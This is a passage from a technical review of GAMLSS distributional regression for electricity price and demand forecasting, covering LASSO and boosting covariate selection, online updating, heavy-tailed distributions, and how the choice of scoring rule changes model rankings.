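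Hirsch and colleagues list three ways to calculate the weights: from the observed second derivative, its expected value (as here) or the squared first derivative. An alternative algorithm by Cole and Green also accounts for how the parameters interact. Ziel argues that improving one parameter at a time can be faster than optimising them all at once, and is less likely to get stuck in a poor solution, provided location comes first, then scale, then shape.

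The algorithm's most useful property is that step 3 can use any method that accepts weights, including penalised splines, decision trees, small neural networks and the LASSO.

### Putting a LASSO inside the loop

Electricity forecasters often have many candidate covariates. Narajewski (2022), in *Probabilistic forecasting of German electricity imbalance prices*, started with 948, but had only 730 days of data for each model. An ordinary regression has no unique solution when there are more coefficients than observations. It starts to fit noise long before that point, and GAMLSS makes the problem worse because it has several equations to fit.

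The traditional remedy is to add or remove covariates one at a time and keep the changes that improve an information criterion. But with 50 candidates in each of two equations, there are $2^{100}$ possible models, so a stepwise search tests only a tiny fraction of them. Hofner, Mayr and Schmid (2014), in *gamboostLSS*, describe such searches as unstable, especially when the relevant covariates may differ between parameters.

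The LASSO fits and selects at once by charging for the size of the coefficients. Groll, Hambuckers and colleagues (2018), in *LASSO-Type Penalization in the Framework of Generalized Additive Models for Location, Scale*, set out the idea for GAMLSS. With a separate penalty $\lambda_k$ for each parameter, the fit maximises

$$\sum_{i} \log f(y_i \mid \theta_{i1}, \dots, \theta_{iK}) \;-\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k \sum_{j} |\beta_{kj}|,$$

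where $\theta_{ik}$ is the value of parameter $k$ for observation $i$. The intercepts carry no penalty. The analyst usually standardises the covariates first, because otherwise the size of a coefficient would depend on whether the wind forecast was in megawatts or gigawatts.

Each equation needs its own penalty because the coefficients are on different scales. In the invented market, an extra gigawatt of residual load adds £1.50 to the mean and 0.02 to the logarithm of the standard deviation. A penalty that suits one equation could easily shrink all the coefficients in the other to zero, or have no effect on them.

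Inside the loop, each weighted regression becomes a weighted LASSO:

$$\min_{\beta} \; \frac{1}{2}\sum_i w_i \Big(z_i - \beta_0 - \sum_j x_{ij}\beta_j\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\beta_j|,$$

with the weights rescaled to add up to 1. Coordinate descent solves this by adjusting one coefficient at a time. For covariate $j$, it first calculates the partial residual $r_i^{(j)}$, the part of the working response that the other covariates leave unexplained. The update is then

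$$\beta_j \leftarrow \frac{S\big(\sum_i w_i x_{ij} r_i^{(j)},\, \lambda\big)}{\sum_i w_i x_{ij}^2}, \qquad S(b, \lambda) = \text{sign}(b)\max(|b| - \lambda, 0).$$

The soft-thresholding function $S$ moves a number towards zero by $\lambda$, or sets it to exactly zero if it is already within $\lambda$ of zero. The algorithm cycles through the covariates until the coefficients stop changing.

When the covariates are standardised and uncorrelated, one round is enough, because each coefficient is its unpenalised value after soft-thresholding. The table shows the results for four coefficients.

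| Unpenalised coefficient | LASSO, penalty 0.15 | Adaptive LASSO, penalty 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| −0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

The LASSO removes the two weak covariates, but it also shrinks the coefficients of the strong ones by 0.15. In a scale equation with a log link, this bias would make the model understate how much a covariate widens the forecast. Shrinking a coefficient from 0.30 to 0.15, for example, reduces the factor that multiplies the standard deviation from 1.35 to 1.16.

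The adaptive LASSO reduces this bias by giving each coefficient its own penalty. In the last column, each penalty is 0.05 divided by the size of the unpenalised coefficient. The coefficient of 0.80 has a penalty of 0.0625, which shrinks it to 0.74. The coefficient of −0.12 has a penalty of 0.42, which is more than enough to remove it. A coefficient is kept here only if its square exceeds 0.05, so its size must be at least 0.22. The adaptive version helps with strong effects but may not help with borderline ones. The coefficient of 0.30, for example, is only just kept and ends up slightly smaller than under the ordinary LASSO.

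### Choosing the size of the penalty

The covariates that the LASSO selects depend on $\lambda$. Software normally fits the model for a sequence of about 100 values of $\lambda$, starting with one large enough to make every coefficient zero and gradually reducing it. Each solution is the starting point for the next fit. The forecaster then has to choose one of these values.

One can make this choice with an information criterion, counting each non-zero coefficient as one degree of freedom. With 1,631 observations, roughly four and a half years of daily data, an extra coefficient must raise twice the log-likelihood by 2 under the AIC, by 4.0 under the Hannan-Quinn criterion and by 7.4 under the BIC. Testing 50 useless covariates one at a time, without shrinkage, would admit about eight by chance under the AIC, about two under the Hannan-Quinn criterion and usually none under the BIC.

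Validation tests each penalty on data that the fit did not use. Narajewski fitted the models on 547 days and chose the penalties by their performance on the next 183. This measures forecasting performance directly, without a formula for complexity. But unless the forecaster refits the model afterwards, the fit leaves out the most recent quarter of the data. Cross-validation avoids this loss by rotating the held-out part. However, random rotation is risky with time series, because a model fitted to Monday and Wednesday can predict Tuesday more easily than it could predict a future day.

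The search is harder when there are several penalties to choose. With 100 candidate values for each of four parameters, a full grid has 100 million combinations. Groll and colleagues acknowledge that a grid search becomes slow and needs a lot of memory with more than two parameters. The alternative is to choose each penalty within its own weighted regression, treating the errors in the working response as if they were normally distributed. Hirsch and colleagues call this local selection and compare it with global selection, which uses the likelihood of the full model.

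On German electricity prices, local and global selection gave very similar forecasts, and global selection took five to ten times as long. This was despite local selection looking hard to justify for the scale, whose working responses are very lopsided, as the price of £110 showed. Local selection also makes it easy to apply a stricter criterion to scale and shape than to location, which Hirsch and colleagues recommend. Ziel explains that the scale estimate is affected by uncertainty in the location as well as its own, so it overfits more easily, and that skewness and tails are often worse still.

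### Software for sparse GAMLSS

Groll and colleagues built their method into bamlss, a package for the statistical language R. They replace the absolute values in the penalty with a quadratic approximation around the current estimates, so that they can use standard Newton steps. The method's main attraction is its treatment of categorical covariates. An ordinary LASSO might keep the coefficient for Monday and drop the one for Tuesday, whereas the group LASSO keeps or drops the day of the week as a whole. The fused LASSO penalises differences between categories, so it can give Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday the same coefficient. The method is designed mainly for linear effects.

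The R package gamlss.lasso runs a LASSO directly at step 3 of the Rigby-Stasinopoulos algorithm. By default, it uses an adaptive LASSO and chooses the penalty by BIC, according to its manual, *Extra Lasso-Type Additive Terms for GAMLSS* (Ziel and Muniain, 2021). A first, ordinary LASSO gives preliminary coefficients $\hat\beta_j$, and a second divides the penalty on each coefficient by $|\hat\beta_j| + 1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of observations. The $1/\sqrt{n}$ term prevents division by zero. With 1,600 observations, the penalty on a covariate that the first LASSO rejected is 40 times the basic one, so the second LASSO can still select it, but only if the data strongly support it. The two stages take about twice as long as one.

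The package gamlss.lasso is also fast because it passes each regression to glmnet, a very fast program for coordinate descent. Ziel timed a normal model with 1,000 observations, 50 candidate covariates in each of the two equations and 100 penalty values. gamlss.lasso took about 0.3 seconds, bamlss about 20, and TensorFlow Probability, a library for probabilistic neural networks, about 70. These timings are from 2021, but the gap comes mostly from the algorithm rather than the computer.

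Ziel used the package on a larger problem, forecasting Walmart sales. Each group of products had a model with about 100 coefficients in every equation, covering recent sales of the product, average sales across the shop and the group, sales a year earlier, the day of the week, and the individual product and shop. Ziel set the penalties using the Hannan-Quinn criterion, and training took between a few seconds and a few minutes per group. The best improvement on the benchmark, an ARIMA time-series model, was 10.5%, compared with about 12% for the best contest entries on the same individual products. That is impressive for a linear model that ignored prices and public holidays. But Ziel reports no version without the penalty, so we cannot tell how much of the gain came from the LASSO.

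### Selection by boosting

Boosting reaches a similar result without an explicit penalty. The R package gamboostLSS, which Hofner and colleagues describe, starts with constant parameters and improves them in small steps. In each cycle, it calculates the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the location predictor, fits a separate simple model to that derivative for each covariate, and keeps only the best one. It adds a small fraction of that fit, typically a tenth, to the predictor, so a covariate that is never chosen stays out of the equation. It then does the same for the scale and shape parameters, using the latest values of the others, and repeats the cycle.

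The four coefficients above show why this resembles a LASSO. In a simple regression with uncorrelated covariates, the first ten steps all update the strongest covariate, whose coefficient rises from 0 to 0.52. The unexplained part of its effect is then smaller than the second covariate's effect of 0.30, so the next step updates the second covariate. After 28 steps the coefficients are 0.69, 0.18, 0 and 0. A LASSO with a penalty of 0.12 would give 0.68, 0.18, 0 and 0. The third covariate enters at step 29, so limiting the number of steps has a similar effect to the LASSO penalty. This limit is usually chosen by cross-validation, separately for each parameter.

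Boosting works even with more covariates than observations, and it can select smooth curves, decision trees and spatial effects as easily as straight lines. A basic LASSO selects single coefficients, so it may drop part of a covariate's spline and keep the rest. Hofner and colleagues use boosting to model stunted growth in 4,000 Indian children, with smooth effects of the ages and body mass indices of mother and child and a spatial effect for the district. The disadvantage of boosting is that it requires a search for the right number of steps for each parameter, and this search again grows quickly with the number of parameters.

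### Updating the model every day

Electricity forecasters usually refit their models each day, and the methods above start from the full history every time. Hirsch and colleagues developed an online version that learns from the new day and can then discard the data. It relies on the fact that coordinate descent doesn't need the individual observations. It needs only two summaries, a matrix $G$ that records how the covariates vary together and a vector $h$ that records how they vary with the working response. When a new observation arrives with covariates $x$ (a row vector), weight $w$ and working response $z$, the update is

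$$G_{\text{new}} = (1-\gamma)\,G_{\text{old}} + w\,x^{\top}x, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = (1-\gamma)\,h_{\text{old}} + w\,x^{\top}z.$$

Coordinate descent then starts from yesterday's coefficients, which are normally close to the new ones. The forgetting factor $\gamma$ reduces the weight of older data. A value of 1/730 gives the model an effective memory of about two years of daily data.

For an ordinary regression, this gives exactly the same answer as refitting. For GAMLSS it is an approximation, because the weights and working responses of past days depend on the coefficients, and the algorithm can no longer revise them.

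Hirsch and colleagues tested both versions on German day-ahead prices, with a separate model for each hour of the day. The first fit used 1,631 days, and the test covered 534 more, to the end of 2020. Every equation had 43 linear terms and curves for five further covariates. The table gives results for models in which all parameters vary, and its times are for the whole test.

| Model | CRPS, refitted daily | Minutes | CRPS, online | Minutes |
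|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, no penalty | 2.934 | 9.0 | 2.972 | 0.5 |
| Normal, LASSO | 2.898 | 95.7 | 2.898 | 1.4 |
| Student's t, no penalty | 2.871 | 59.9 | 2.922 | 0.8 |
| Student's t, LASSO | 2.863 | 207.8 | 2.893 | 3.1 |
| Johnson's SU, no penalty | 4.217 | 67.1 | over 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Johnson's SU, LASSO | 2.821 | 551.6 | 2.855 | 5.4 |

With daily refitting, the LASSO lowers CRPS by only 1.2% for the normal distribution and 0.3% for Student's t. For Johnson's SU, the LASSO version is the best model in the table and the unpenalised version is useless. Four equations of 48 terms each are evidently too many to fit without a penalty. The unpenalised version seems to have failed through a small number of absurd forecasts, since its log score was only slightly worse than the LASSO's (2.98 against 2.94). A standard deviation a million times too large adds about 14 to the log score for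 that hour, which has almost no effect on an average over 12,816 forecasts. CRPS is measured in euros and grows roughly in proportion to a standard deviation that large, so even one such forecast can ruin the average.

The online LASSO was 67 to 102 times faster than daily refitting, and its CRPS was at most 1.2% higher. Even the slowest model in the table took only about a minute per day, which is fast enough for a daily auction. The time saved matters more to someone who wants to test dozens of specifications on years of data, or who trades in a market where prices change every few minutes.

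Forgetting old data may affect accuracy more than the approximation does. With an effective memory of one year, the CRPS of the online Student's t model fell from 2.893 to 2.821, equal to the best daily refitted model in the table, and the test took 6.6 minutes instead of more than nine hours. However, the daily refits weighted old and new data equally and might also have improved with forgetting. A forecaster would also have had to choose the one-year memory without seeing the test results.

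### LASSO before GAMLSS

A LASSO can also come before the GAMLSS instead of inside it, and descriptions of forecasting systems do not always make clear which they mean. LEAR, the linear benchmark for electricity prices, uses a LASSO to predict a single number from recent prices, forecasts of demand and renewable output, and the day of the week. To get a distribution, the forecaster needs a further step. One option is to add resampled past errors, as Narajewski did with a similar LASSO model. Another is to give the point forecast $\hat p$ to a small GAMLSS as a covariate:

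$$\mu = a + b\,\hat p, \qquad \log \sigma = c + d\,\hat p.$$

This model has only four coefficients, so it is robust and quick to fit. It can correct a biased point forecast and widen the distribution when the expected price is high. The same method works with a point forecast from any source, including a neural network.

LEAR's weakness is that its LASSO selects covariates only for their effect on the average price. If public holidays make prices more erratic without raising or lowering the average, the LASSO is likely to drop the holiday covariate, and the scale equation will omit it unless the forecaster adds it separately. Using a LASSO in every equation could remove holidays from the mean equation and keep them in the scale equation. This approach also gives less weight to erratic hours when estimating the mean, while a standard LASSO weights all hours equally.

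In the two-stage version, the point forecast has smaller errors on the days it was trained on than on new days. If the GAMLSS estimates its standard deviation from those training days, its distributions will be too narrow. The forecaster therefore has to generate each past forecast using only data available at the time, and fit the second stage to those forecasts.

### Heavy tails and failed convergence

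The most visible failure is that the algorithm does not converge. Extreme outcomes usually cause this, because they produce very large working responses. If the price on the still evening had been £200, the error would have been 8.5 standard deviations and the working response for the scale 38.4, compared with a current predictor of 2.6. One such hour among a hundred would raise the average working response by 0.36, enough to increase the standard deviation by 43% in a single step. In a regression with many covariates, any covariate with an unusual value in that hour could get a large coefficient, which a log link would turn into a very large standard deviation in other hours.

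German imbalance prices, which traders pay or receive for deviating from their schedules, have ranged from about −€6,500 to €24,500 per megawatt-hour. gamlss.lasso had trouble converging on this data, so Narajewski fitted the same kind of model in neural-network software instead. Ziel also notes that weighted least squares relies on finite variances, so methods that maximise the likelihood directly are safer for extremely heavy tails.

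A heavier-tailed distribution often helps, because it gives spikes a higher probability. Under a Student's t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom and the same scale parameter, the working response for the price of £200 is 5.9 instead of 38.4, and no price could push it above 6.1. But a more flexible distribution doesn't always help. Hirsch and Ziel (2022), in *Simulation-based Forecasting for Intraday Power Markets*, modelled price changes over five-minute intervals. Some changes exceeded €2,000 in 2020, when half were within about 50 cents of zero. They used an adaptive LASSO in every equation, and the logident link to stop the scale from exploding. Their model with a skewed t distribution was still very sensitive to outliers, and the one with Johnson's SU distribution forecast significantly better.

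Aeberhard, Cantoni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Fitting for Generalized Additive Models for Location, Scale and Shape*, change the likelihood instead of the distribution. They limit the influence of any observation that the model considers very improbable. An observation with log-likelihood $\ell_i$ gets the weight

$$\frac{e^{\ell_i + c}}{1 + e^{\ell_i + c}},$$

where the constant $c$ sets how tolerant the fit is. With $c = 10$ and the normal distribution for the still evening, a price of £85 has a weight of 0.998 and a price of £110 a weight of 0.992. A price of £200 has a weight of practically zero. A correction term keeps the estimates from being biased when the assumed distribution is right, and matching versions of the AIC and BIC stop outliers from distorting the choice of penalty as well. Aeberhard and colleagues use penalties for smoothness, not a LASSO.

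Their example is a brain scan with two measurements so extreme that they were excluded from an earlier analysis. Robust fitting is well suited to faulty measurements like these, but an electricity price of £200 is usually real, and traders want to be warned about it. A model fitted to ignore such prices would converge easily but underestimate the risk.

### Errors that spread between equations

Covariate selection creates new ways for a mistake in the location equation to distort the estimated scale. Suppose that on windy nights the standard deviation is £7.40 all year round, but prices are £10 lower on public holidays. If the LASSO drops the holiday covariate from the location equation, every holiday forecast is £10 too high, and holidays appear to have a standard deviation of £12.40. The LASSO could well then select the holiday covariate in the scale equation, with a coefficient of around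 0.5 before shrinkage, even though holidays don't affect the spread.

Overfitting has the opposite effect and makes the estimated standard deviation too small. A mean equation with 100 unpenalised coefficients, fitted to 547 days, absorbs about 18% of the variance of pure noise, so the estimate is about 10% too low. Hirsch and colleagues warn of a similar effect when the online algorithm discounts past data too quickly, because the location then follows the latest prices so closely that little error remains for estimating the scale.

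Hirsch and colleagues also point out that a single extreme price could mean a larger scale, a heavier tail or more skewness, and one observation is not enough to tell which. In their online algorithm, the parameter updated first in each cycle tends to be adjusted most. The LASSO makes such problems less common but does not remove them. When they replaced the curves in the online models with straight lines, CRPS rose by 7% to 8% for the normal and Student's t distributions, so the curves clearly helped there. For Johnson's SU, CRPS fell by about 1%. They attribute this to overfitting and ambiguity in the skewness and tail equations, despite the penalty.

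### Which covariates get chosen

Many covariates in energy data are nearly identical. Narajewski's 948 candidates included wind forecasts for all 96 quarter-hours of the day, and the forecast for 18:00 is probably almost the same as the one for 18:15. If two covariates are identical, coefficients of 0.6 and 0 give the same fit and the same penalty as 0.3 and 0.3, so the LASSO criterion does not distinguish between these solutions.

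When two covariates are nearly identical, which one the LASSO selects first often depends on chance. Suppose two standardised covariates have a correlation of 0.99 and only one of them affects the outcome, with a coefficient of 0.5 against noise with a standard deviation of 1. In two years of daily data, the wrong one has about a one in six chance of appearing more strongly related to the outcome and entering the model first. The forecasts would hardly suffer, because the two covariates move together, but the list of selected covariates would mislead anyone who wants to read the equations as an explanation.

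The elastic net, which adds a penalty on squared coefficients, is a standard remedy for correlated covariates because it tends to share the effect between them. In Hirsch and colleagues' online study, however, it worsened CRPS from 2.855 to 3.171 for Johnson's SU. Another remedy is to repeat the selection on many random halves of the data and keep only the covariates that are chosen most of the time. *Stability selection for component-wise gradient boosting in multiple dimensions* (2016) applies this to boosted GAMLSS. Repeating the selection guards against covariates chosen by chance, but two nearly identical covariates can both be dropped if each is chosen in only some of the repetitions.

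Ziel and Muniain write in their manual that the adaptive LASSO has the oracle property, which means that with enough data it finds the right covariates and estimates their coefficients as well as if those covariates had been known in advance. Statisticians have proved consistent selection for models with equations for the mean and variance, both for independent observations and for time series. But Hirsch and colleagues know of no such proof for GAMLSS in general, with any distribution and up to four linked equations.

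In practice, analysts can instead test the selection by simulation. The example in the gamlss.lasso manual generates 500 observations with 50 covariates, of which on average five affect the mean and five the standard deviation, and prints the estimated coefficients beside the true ones. An analyst can repeat this with covariates as correlated, and outcomes as heavy-tailed, as those in the real data, and count how often the LASSO selects the right covariates.

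## Does it help to let every parameter vary?

A Johnson's SU model can have two more equations than a normal model, one for skewness and one for tail weight. These equations are hard to estimate and give a person more to interpret, so they are worth including only if they improve the forecasts. The cleanest test changes only which parameters have an equation and keeps the data, covariates and selection method the same. Ciarreta and colleagues ran a test close to this on day-ahead electricity prices in Spain from 2020 to 2024.

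### Five models of Spanish prices

They fitted a separate model for each hour of the day on a rolling two-year window and forecast 1,097 days. For each equation, a LASSO selected from nearly 200 terms: forecasts of wind, solar power and demand, a week of past prices, the previous day's highest and lowest prices, the weekday, the month, and indicators for events such as the war in Ukraine. All five models had equations for location and scale, so they differ only in the distribution family and its shape parameters. The table gives the mean absolute error and the pinball loss at four quantiles, in euros per megawatt-hour.

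| Model | Parameters with an equation | Mean absolute error | 1% quantile | 5% quantile | 95% quantile | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive benchmark | none | 25.29 | 1.66 | 4.68 | 4.84 | 1.76 |
| Normal | 2 of 2 | 19.44 | 1.87 | 3.92 | 3.41 | 1.55 |
| Sinh-arcsinh | 2 of 4 | 19.34 | 1.24 | 3.86 | 4.01 | 1.42 |
| Johnson's SU | 2 of 4 | 21.89 | 3.53 | 5.95 | 3.85 | 1.38 |
| Johnson's SU | 3 of 4 | 19.70 | 1.20 | 3.67 | 3.99 | 1.63 |
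| Johnson's SU | 4 of 4 | 19.39 | 1.13 | 3.53 | 3.41 | 1.29 |

Johnson's SU with four equations has the lowest loss at every quantile, tied with the normal distribution at 95%. Its loss is 17% lower than the normal's at the 99% quantile and 40% lower at the 1% quantile. The mean absolute error hardly differs, so the benefit is in the tails. However, the normal is a weak comparison in the lower tail. At the 1% quantile, it has a higher loss than the naive benchmark, which repeats the price from the day before (or from the previous weekend) and assumes normal errors.

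A single forecast seems to be responsible for the poor scores of the version with constant shape parameters. Its mean absolute error between 02:00 and 03:00 is €71.04, while those of the other GAMLSS models are all close to €12.80. The standard error of that average is €58.23, almost exactly the size of the excess. One error of about €64,000 among the 1,097 forecasts would produce this pattern. The pinball losses for the same hour suggest that the whole predicted distribution was too high by about that much. The version with three equations seems to have had a similar failure between 07:00 and 08:00, with a forecast about €7,200 too low. Prices in this market must lie between −€500 and €4,000, so checking the forecasts against those limits would have caught both errors.

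We can estimate what the two versions would have scored without these failures by giving each of them the other's loss for the hour in which it failed. (The figure marked "about" is inferred from the standard error.)

| Johnson's SU | Mean absolute error | 1% quantile | 5% quantile | 95% quantile | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant shape | 19.46 | about 1.2 | 3.65 | 3.73 | 1.36 |
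| Equation for skewness | 19.43 | 1.20 | 3.66 | 3.73 | 1.36 |
| Equations for skewness and tail weight | 19.39 | 1.13 | 3.53 | 3.41 | 1.29 |

An equation for skewness alone made almost no difference. Adding one for tail weight lowered the pinball loss by between 3% and 9%. Most of the improvement over the normal distribution at the 1% and 99% quantiles therefore came from choosing a more flexible family, which needs only two extra constants. At the 95% quantile, constant shape parameters made the forecasts worse than the normal's, and the additional equations only brought them back to about the same accuracy.

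The likely reason is that the shape of the Spanish price distribution changed greatly. Excess kurtosis, a measure of tail weight that is zero for a normal distribution, fell from 5.0 in 2022 to −1.1 in 2024. Skewness fell from 1.0 in 2022 to −0.4 in 2023. A model with constant shape parameters, fitted to two years that included the energy crisis, would still predict heavy tails in calmer months. However, these statistics describe raw prices, so some of the change may come from shifts in location and scale that every model could follow.

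At the 99% quantile, the four-equation model's entire advantage over the normal model comes from the four hours between 19:00 and 23:00. In the other twenty hours, its average loss is 1.19, compared with 1.17 for the normal model. Someone who cares mainly about solar power at midday could use the simpler model without losing accuracy at that quantile.

Diebold-Mariano tests support the additional equations. At each of the four quantiles, the four-equation model is significantly better than at least one of the other two Johnson's SU versions. In most of the comparisons where it is not significantly better, a failed forecast dominates the result. But the tests pool the 24 hours without allowing for errors that neighbouring hours share, so they probably overstate the certainty. Ciarreta and colleagues report neither CRPS nor coverage. Their only benchmark from outside the GAMLSS family is a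 naive forecast, so their results rank the GAMLSS models but cannot show how good the best one is.

### Why demand may be different

When Chęć and colleagues gave the shape parameters their own equations in models of electricity demand, the forecasts did not improve.

One explanation is that price depends on demand through a supply curve, which is usually flat in the middle and steep at both ends. Suppose the forecast of residual load may be wrong by 5 gigawatts in either direction. On an evening when supply is tight, 5 gigawatts more might raise the price by £60, and 5 gigawatts less might lower it by £15. On a very windy night, 5 gigawatts more might raise the price by only £10, and 5 gigawatts less might lower it by £40. The same symmetrical error thus gives a long upper tail in the evening and a long lower tail at night, and a constant skewness parameter cannot describe both.

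By this argument, an equation for skewness should have helped in Spain, but on its own it did not. This may be because the skewness of Johnson's SU depends on both shape parameters, and $\nu$ has little effect when $\tau$ is large and the distribution is close to normal. A model may need to vary both parameters for its forecasts to be symmetrical on ordinary days and skewed on tense ones.

Demand does not pass through such a curve, and adding up many customers makes its distribution more regular. If one household's demand has a skewness of 2 and households behave independently, the total for 1,000 of them has a skewness of $2/\sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.06. Real households share the same weather and holidays, so adding them up reduces skewness less, but the reduction would explain why Gilbert and colleagues needed a skewed distribution only for single households.

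In *Risk-Aware Pump Control in Water Supply Systems*, Kley-Holsteg (2026) made a similar distinction for a German water supplier, using a normal distribution for water demand and Student's t for electricity prices. For day-ahead prices, the location equation had 128 covariates, while the scale and tail weight equations had 11 each. This model was marginally better than a LEAR-based alternative. For water demand, a model that estimated the mean first and the variance afterwards was slightly better than the GAMLSS, though the difference was generally not significant.

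Extra equations can also prevent a model from being fitted. *Ensemble-Based Peak Demand Probability Density Forecasting* (2025) describes an attempt to forecast peak demand on PJM, a large power grid in the eastern United States, with equations for the location, scale and shape of an extreme-value distribution. Each equation had curves for forecast demand and temperature, plus categories for the day of the week, the day of the month and the month. The R package gamlss failed to converge in every configuration. The categories alone add 47 coefficients to each equation, apparently without a LASSO to remove any, so the failure may be due as much to the specification as to the method. gamlss did converge on another problem in the paper.

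### Tails that follow the weather

A compromise between a constant tail and an equation for every shape parameter is to let the tail's width vary and keep its shape fixed. Browell and Fasiolo tested this on British net load (demand minus small-scale generation). They used half-hourly data for 14 regions from 2014 to 2018, when small-scale solar capacity grew from 3 to 13 gigawatts.

They used quantile regression for the middle of the distribution, usually from the 2.5% to the 97.5% quantile. Beyond those thresholds they used the generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extremes. It gives the probability that an outcome already past the threshold exceeds it by more than $e$:

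$$P(\text{excess} > e) = \left(1 + \frac{\xi e}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The shape $\xi$ was constant, while the scale $\sigma$ was constant in one version and varied with the weather and expected net load in the other.

Quantile regression alone was not calibrated below the 1% quantile or above the 99% quantile in any region. Both Pareto versions were consistent with calibration. The version with a varying scale gave clearly narrower intervals at the 99.5% to 99.9% levels in the three regions that Browell and Fasiolo illustrate, so the extra equation improved sharpness without a visible loss of calibration.

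To express the gain in practical terms, they calculated how much reserve, or spare flexibility, a grid operator would need to cover all but a chosen share of half-hours. The table shows how much less reserve the operator would need with the varying scale.

| Share of half-hours left uncovered | Reduction, lower tail | Reduction, upper tail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 9.1% | 3.2% |
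| 0.05% | 13.9% | 5.3% |
| 0.01% | 24.6% | 10.8% |

The reduction grows further out because the formula multiplies $\sigma$ by a larger number there. When $\xi$ is close to zero and the threshold is the 2.5% quantile, the 0.25% quantile lies $\sigma \log 10$, or 2.3 times $\sigma$, beyond the threshold, and the 0.01% quantile lies 5.5 times $\sigma$ beyond it. The thresholds already respond to the weather in both versions, so a better $\sigma$ matters more for quantiles further from the threshold.

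In the lower tail, the varying scale required less reserve than a constant one in 56% to 81% of half-hours, depending on the level, and more in the rest. In an example from a region with a lot of solar power, it required less in the small hours and more around midday, so an operator using a constant scale would have paid for unnecessary reserve at night and taken too much risk at noon.

These results are good evidence for giving the scale of the tail its own equation, but they don't show whether the shape should have one. The most extreme figures also depend heavily on the Pareto formula. In a year of half-hourly data, 0.01% is fewer than two observations per region, too few to check calibration at that level directly.

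### Modelling 24 prices at once

The models so far treat each hour separately. A battery owner who buys in one hour and sells in another also needs to know how the prices move together, and a GAMLSS can model that too. Hirsch (2025), in *Online Multivariate Regularized Distributional Regression for High-dimensional Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting*, models the 24 German day-ahead prices as a single draw from a 24-dimensional t distribution. The distribution has 24 location parameters, one parameter for tail weight, and a matrix with 300 distinct entries for the scales and the dependence between hours. Each of these 325 quantities can have its own equation.

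Fitting all 300 matrix entries would risk overfitting, so Hirsch starts with independent hours and adds links gradually, first between neighbouring hours, then between hours two apart, and so on until an information criterion stops improving. In a test on the training data, links between neighbours brought nearly all of the improvement in the log score, and adding links between hours more than about four apart made forecasts worse. With the BIC as the criterion, the process stopped at immediate neighbours, which leaves 47 entries to fit.

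Hirsch then compared several versions of this model with simpler ones. The table shows the results for 2021 to 2023, which include the energy crisis. Lower is better for the three scores. The last column gives the share of days on which all 24 prices stayed inside a band meant to contain them on 95% of days.

| Model | Mean absolute error | CRPS | Log score | Days inside band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
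| LEAR, independent hours | 27.24 | 20.46 | 128.8 | 77% |
| LEAR, linked hours | 27.25 | 20.46 | 97.2 | 74% |
| LEAR with GARCH | 27.24 | 19.30 | 115.5 | 92% |
| Hourly GAMLSS, linked by a copula | 27.89 | 20.30 | 92.3 | 96% |
| Joint GAMLSS with LASSO | 38.64 | 29.17 | 87.9 | 86% |

The joint GAMLSS has the best log score but by far the worst CRPS and mean absolute error. Its CRPS is 51% higher than that of LEAR with GARCH. The copula model is a separate GAMLSS for each hour plus a set of correlations that Hirsch updates daily but does not link to covariates. Its log score is 4.4 points worse than the joint model's, but its CRPS is 30% lower and its band covers almost exactly the right share of days. For most purposes, the copula model looks like the better choice. Linking the hours helps a great deal, but letting the links depend on covariates adds much less and makes the CRPS much worse.

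### How the score changes the winner

The disagreement arises partly because the scores measure different things. Hirsch calculates CRPS and mean absolute error hour by hour, so neither measures how prices in different hours move together. In the plain LEAR models, linking the hours leaves CRPS unchanged at 20.46 but improves the log score, which uses the joint density of all 24 prices, by almost 32 points.

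A simple calculation shows how such large gains are possible. Suppose that the errors are normal and those in neighbouring hours have a correlation of $\rho = 0.9$, with no direct links between other hours. A forecaster who knows this has an average log score better than one who assumes independence by

$$-\frac{23}{2}\log(1 - \rho^2) \approx 19,$$

even if their forecasts for each separate hour are identical.

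The scores also treat mistakes about the spread differently. Suppose that prices are normal with a standard deviation of £10, and that three forecasters know the mean but state different standard deviations. Their average scores are:

| Stated standard deviation | CRPS | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| £5 | £6.10 | 4.53 |
| £10 | £5.64 | 3.72 |
| £20 | £6.56 | 4.04 |

Both CRPS and the log score are proper, so the true distribution gets the best expected score. But CRPS rates the forecast that is too narrow above the one that is too wide, and the log score does the reverse. This helps the plain LEAR models on CRPS, since their bands are much too narrow. No model in such a comparison is exactly right, so the ranking depends partly on which kind of error the chosen score penalises less.

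The remaining reason is that the joint model gives less weight to erratic days when estimating the mean, and errors in euros are largest on those days. Over the whole test, from the end of 2018 to 2023, Hirsch separated the tenth of days with the widest gap between the lowest and highest price. On those days the joint model's CRPS was 78.7, compared with 37.9 for LEAR with linked hours, while on the other days it was 12.3, compared with 11.0. The joint model's log score was better in both groups.

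Scores designed for several hours at once also rank different models first. The energy score, which extends CRPS to whole days, was best for LEAR with GARCH in 2021 to 2023. The variogram score, which compares predicted and actual differences between hours, was best in its usual form for LEAR with linked hours. Hirsch concentrates on the log score because the joint model maximises likelihood. This is a reasonable test of whether the method achieves its aim, but it favours models trained to maximise likelihood.

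The choice of score may also explain part of the contrast between the results for Spanish prices and electricity demand. Ciarreta and colleagues scored four quantiles near the edges of the distribution, whereas Chęć and colleagues averaged the pinball loss over 99 percentiles. In the Spanish data, the loss at the median is about €9.70, half the mean absolute error, and the average over all percentiles would be roughly €7. The €0.26 improvement at the 99% quantile would lower that average by less than a third of a cent. Shape equations could therefore noticeably improve the outermost quantiles of a demand forecast without visibly changing the average loss.

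## What can a person learn from a fitted GAMLSS?

Giving a parameter its own equation is useful both because it can improve forecasts of the tails and because people can read the equation afterwards. On their website, Rigby and Stasinopoulos describe most GAMLSS models as interpretable. This is true of a model with four coefficients, but electricity forecasters often start with hundreds of covariates and up to four equations, and it is less clear what anyone can learn from the resulting models.

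### Three meanings of interpretability

People who call a model interpretable may mean that they can follow the whole calculation, see what each covariate does, or explain a particular forecast. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argues that such claims mean little until people say which sense they mean. His terms are still in use, for example in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026).

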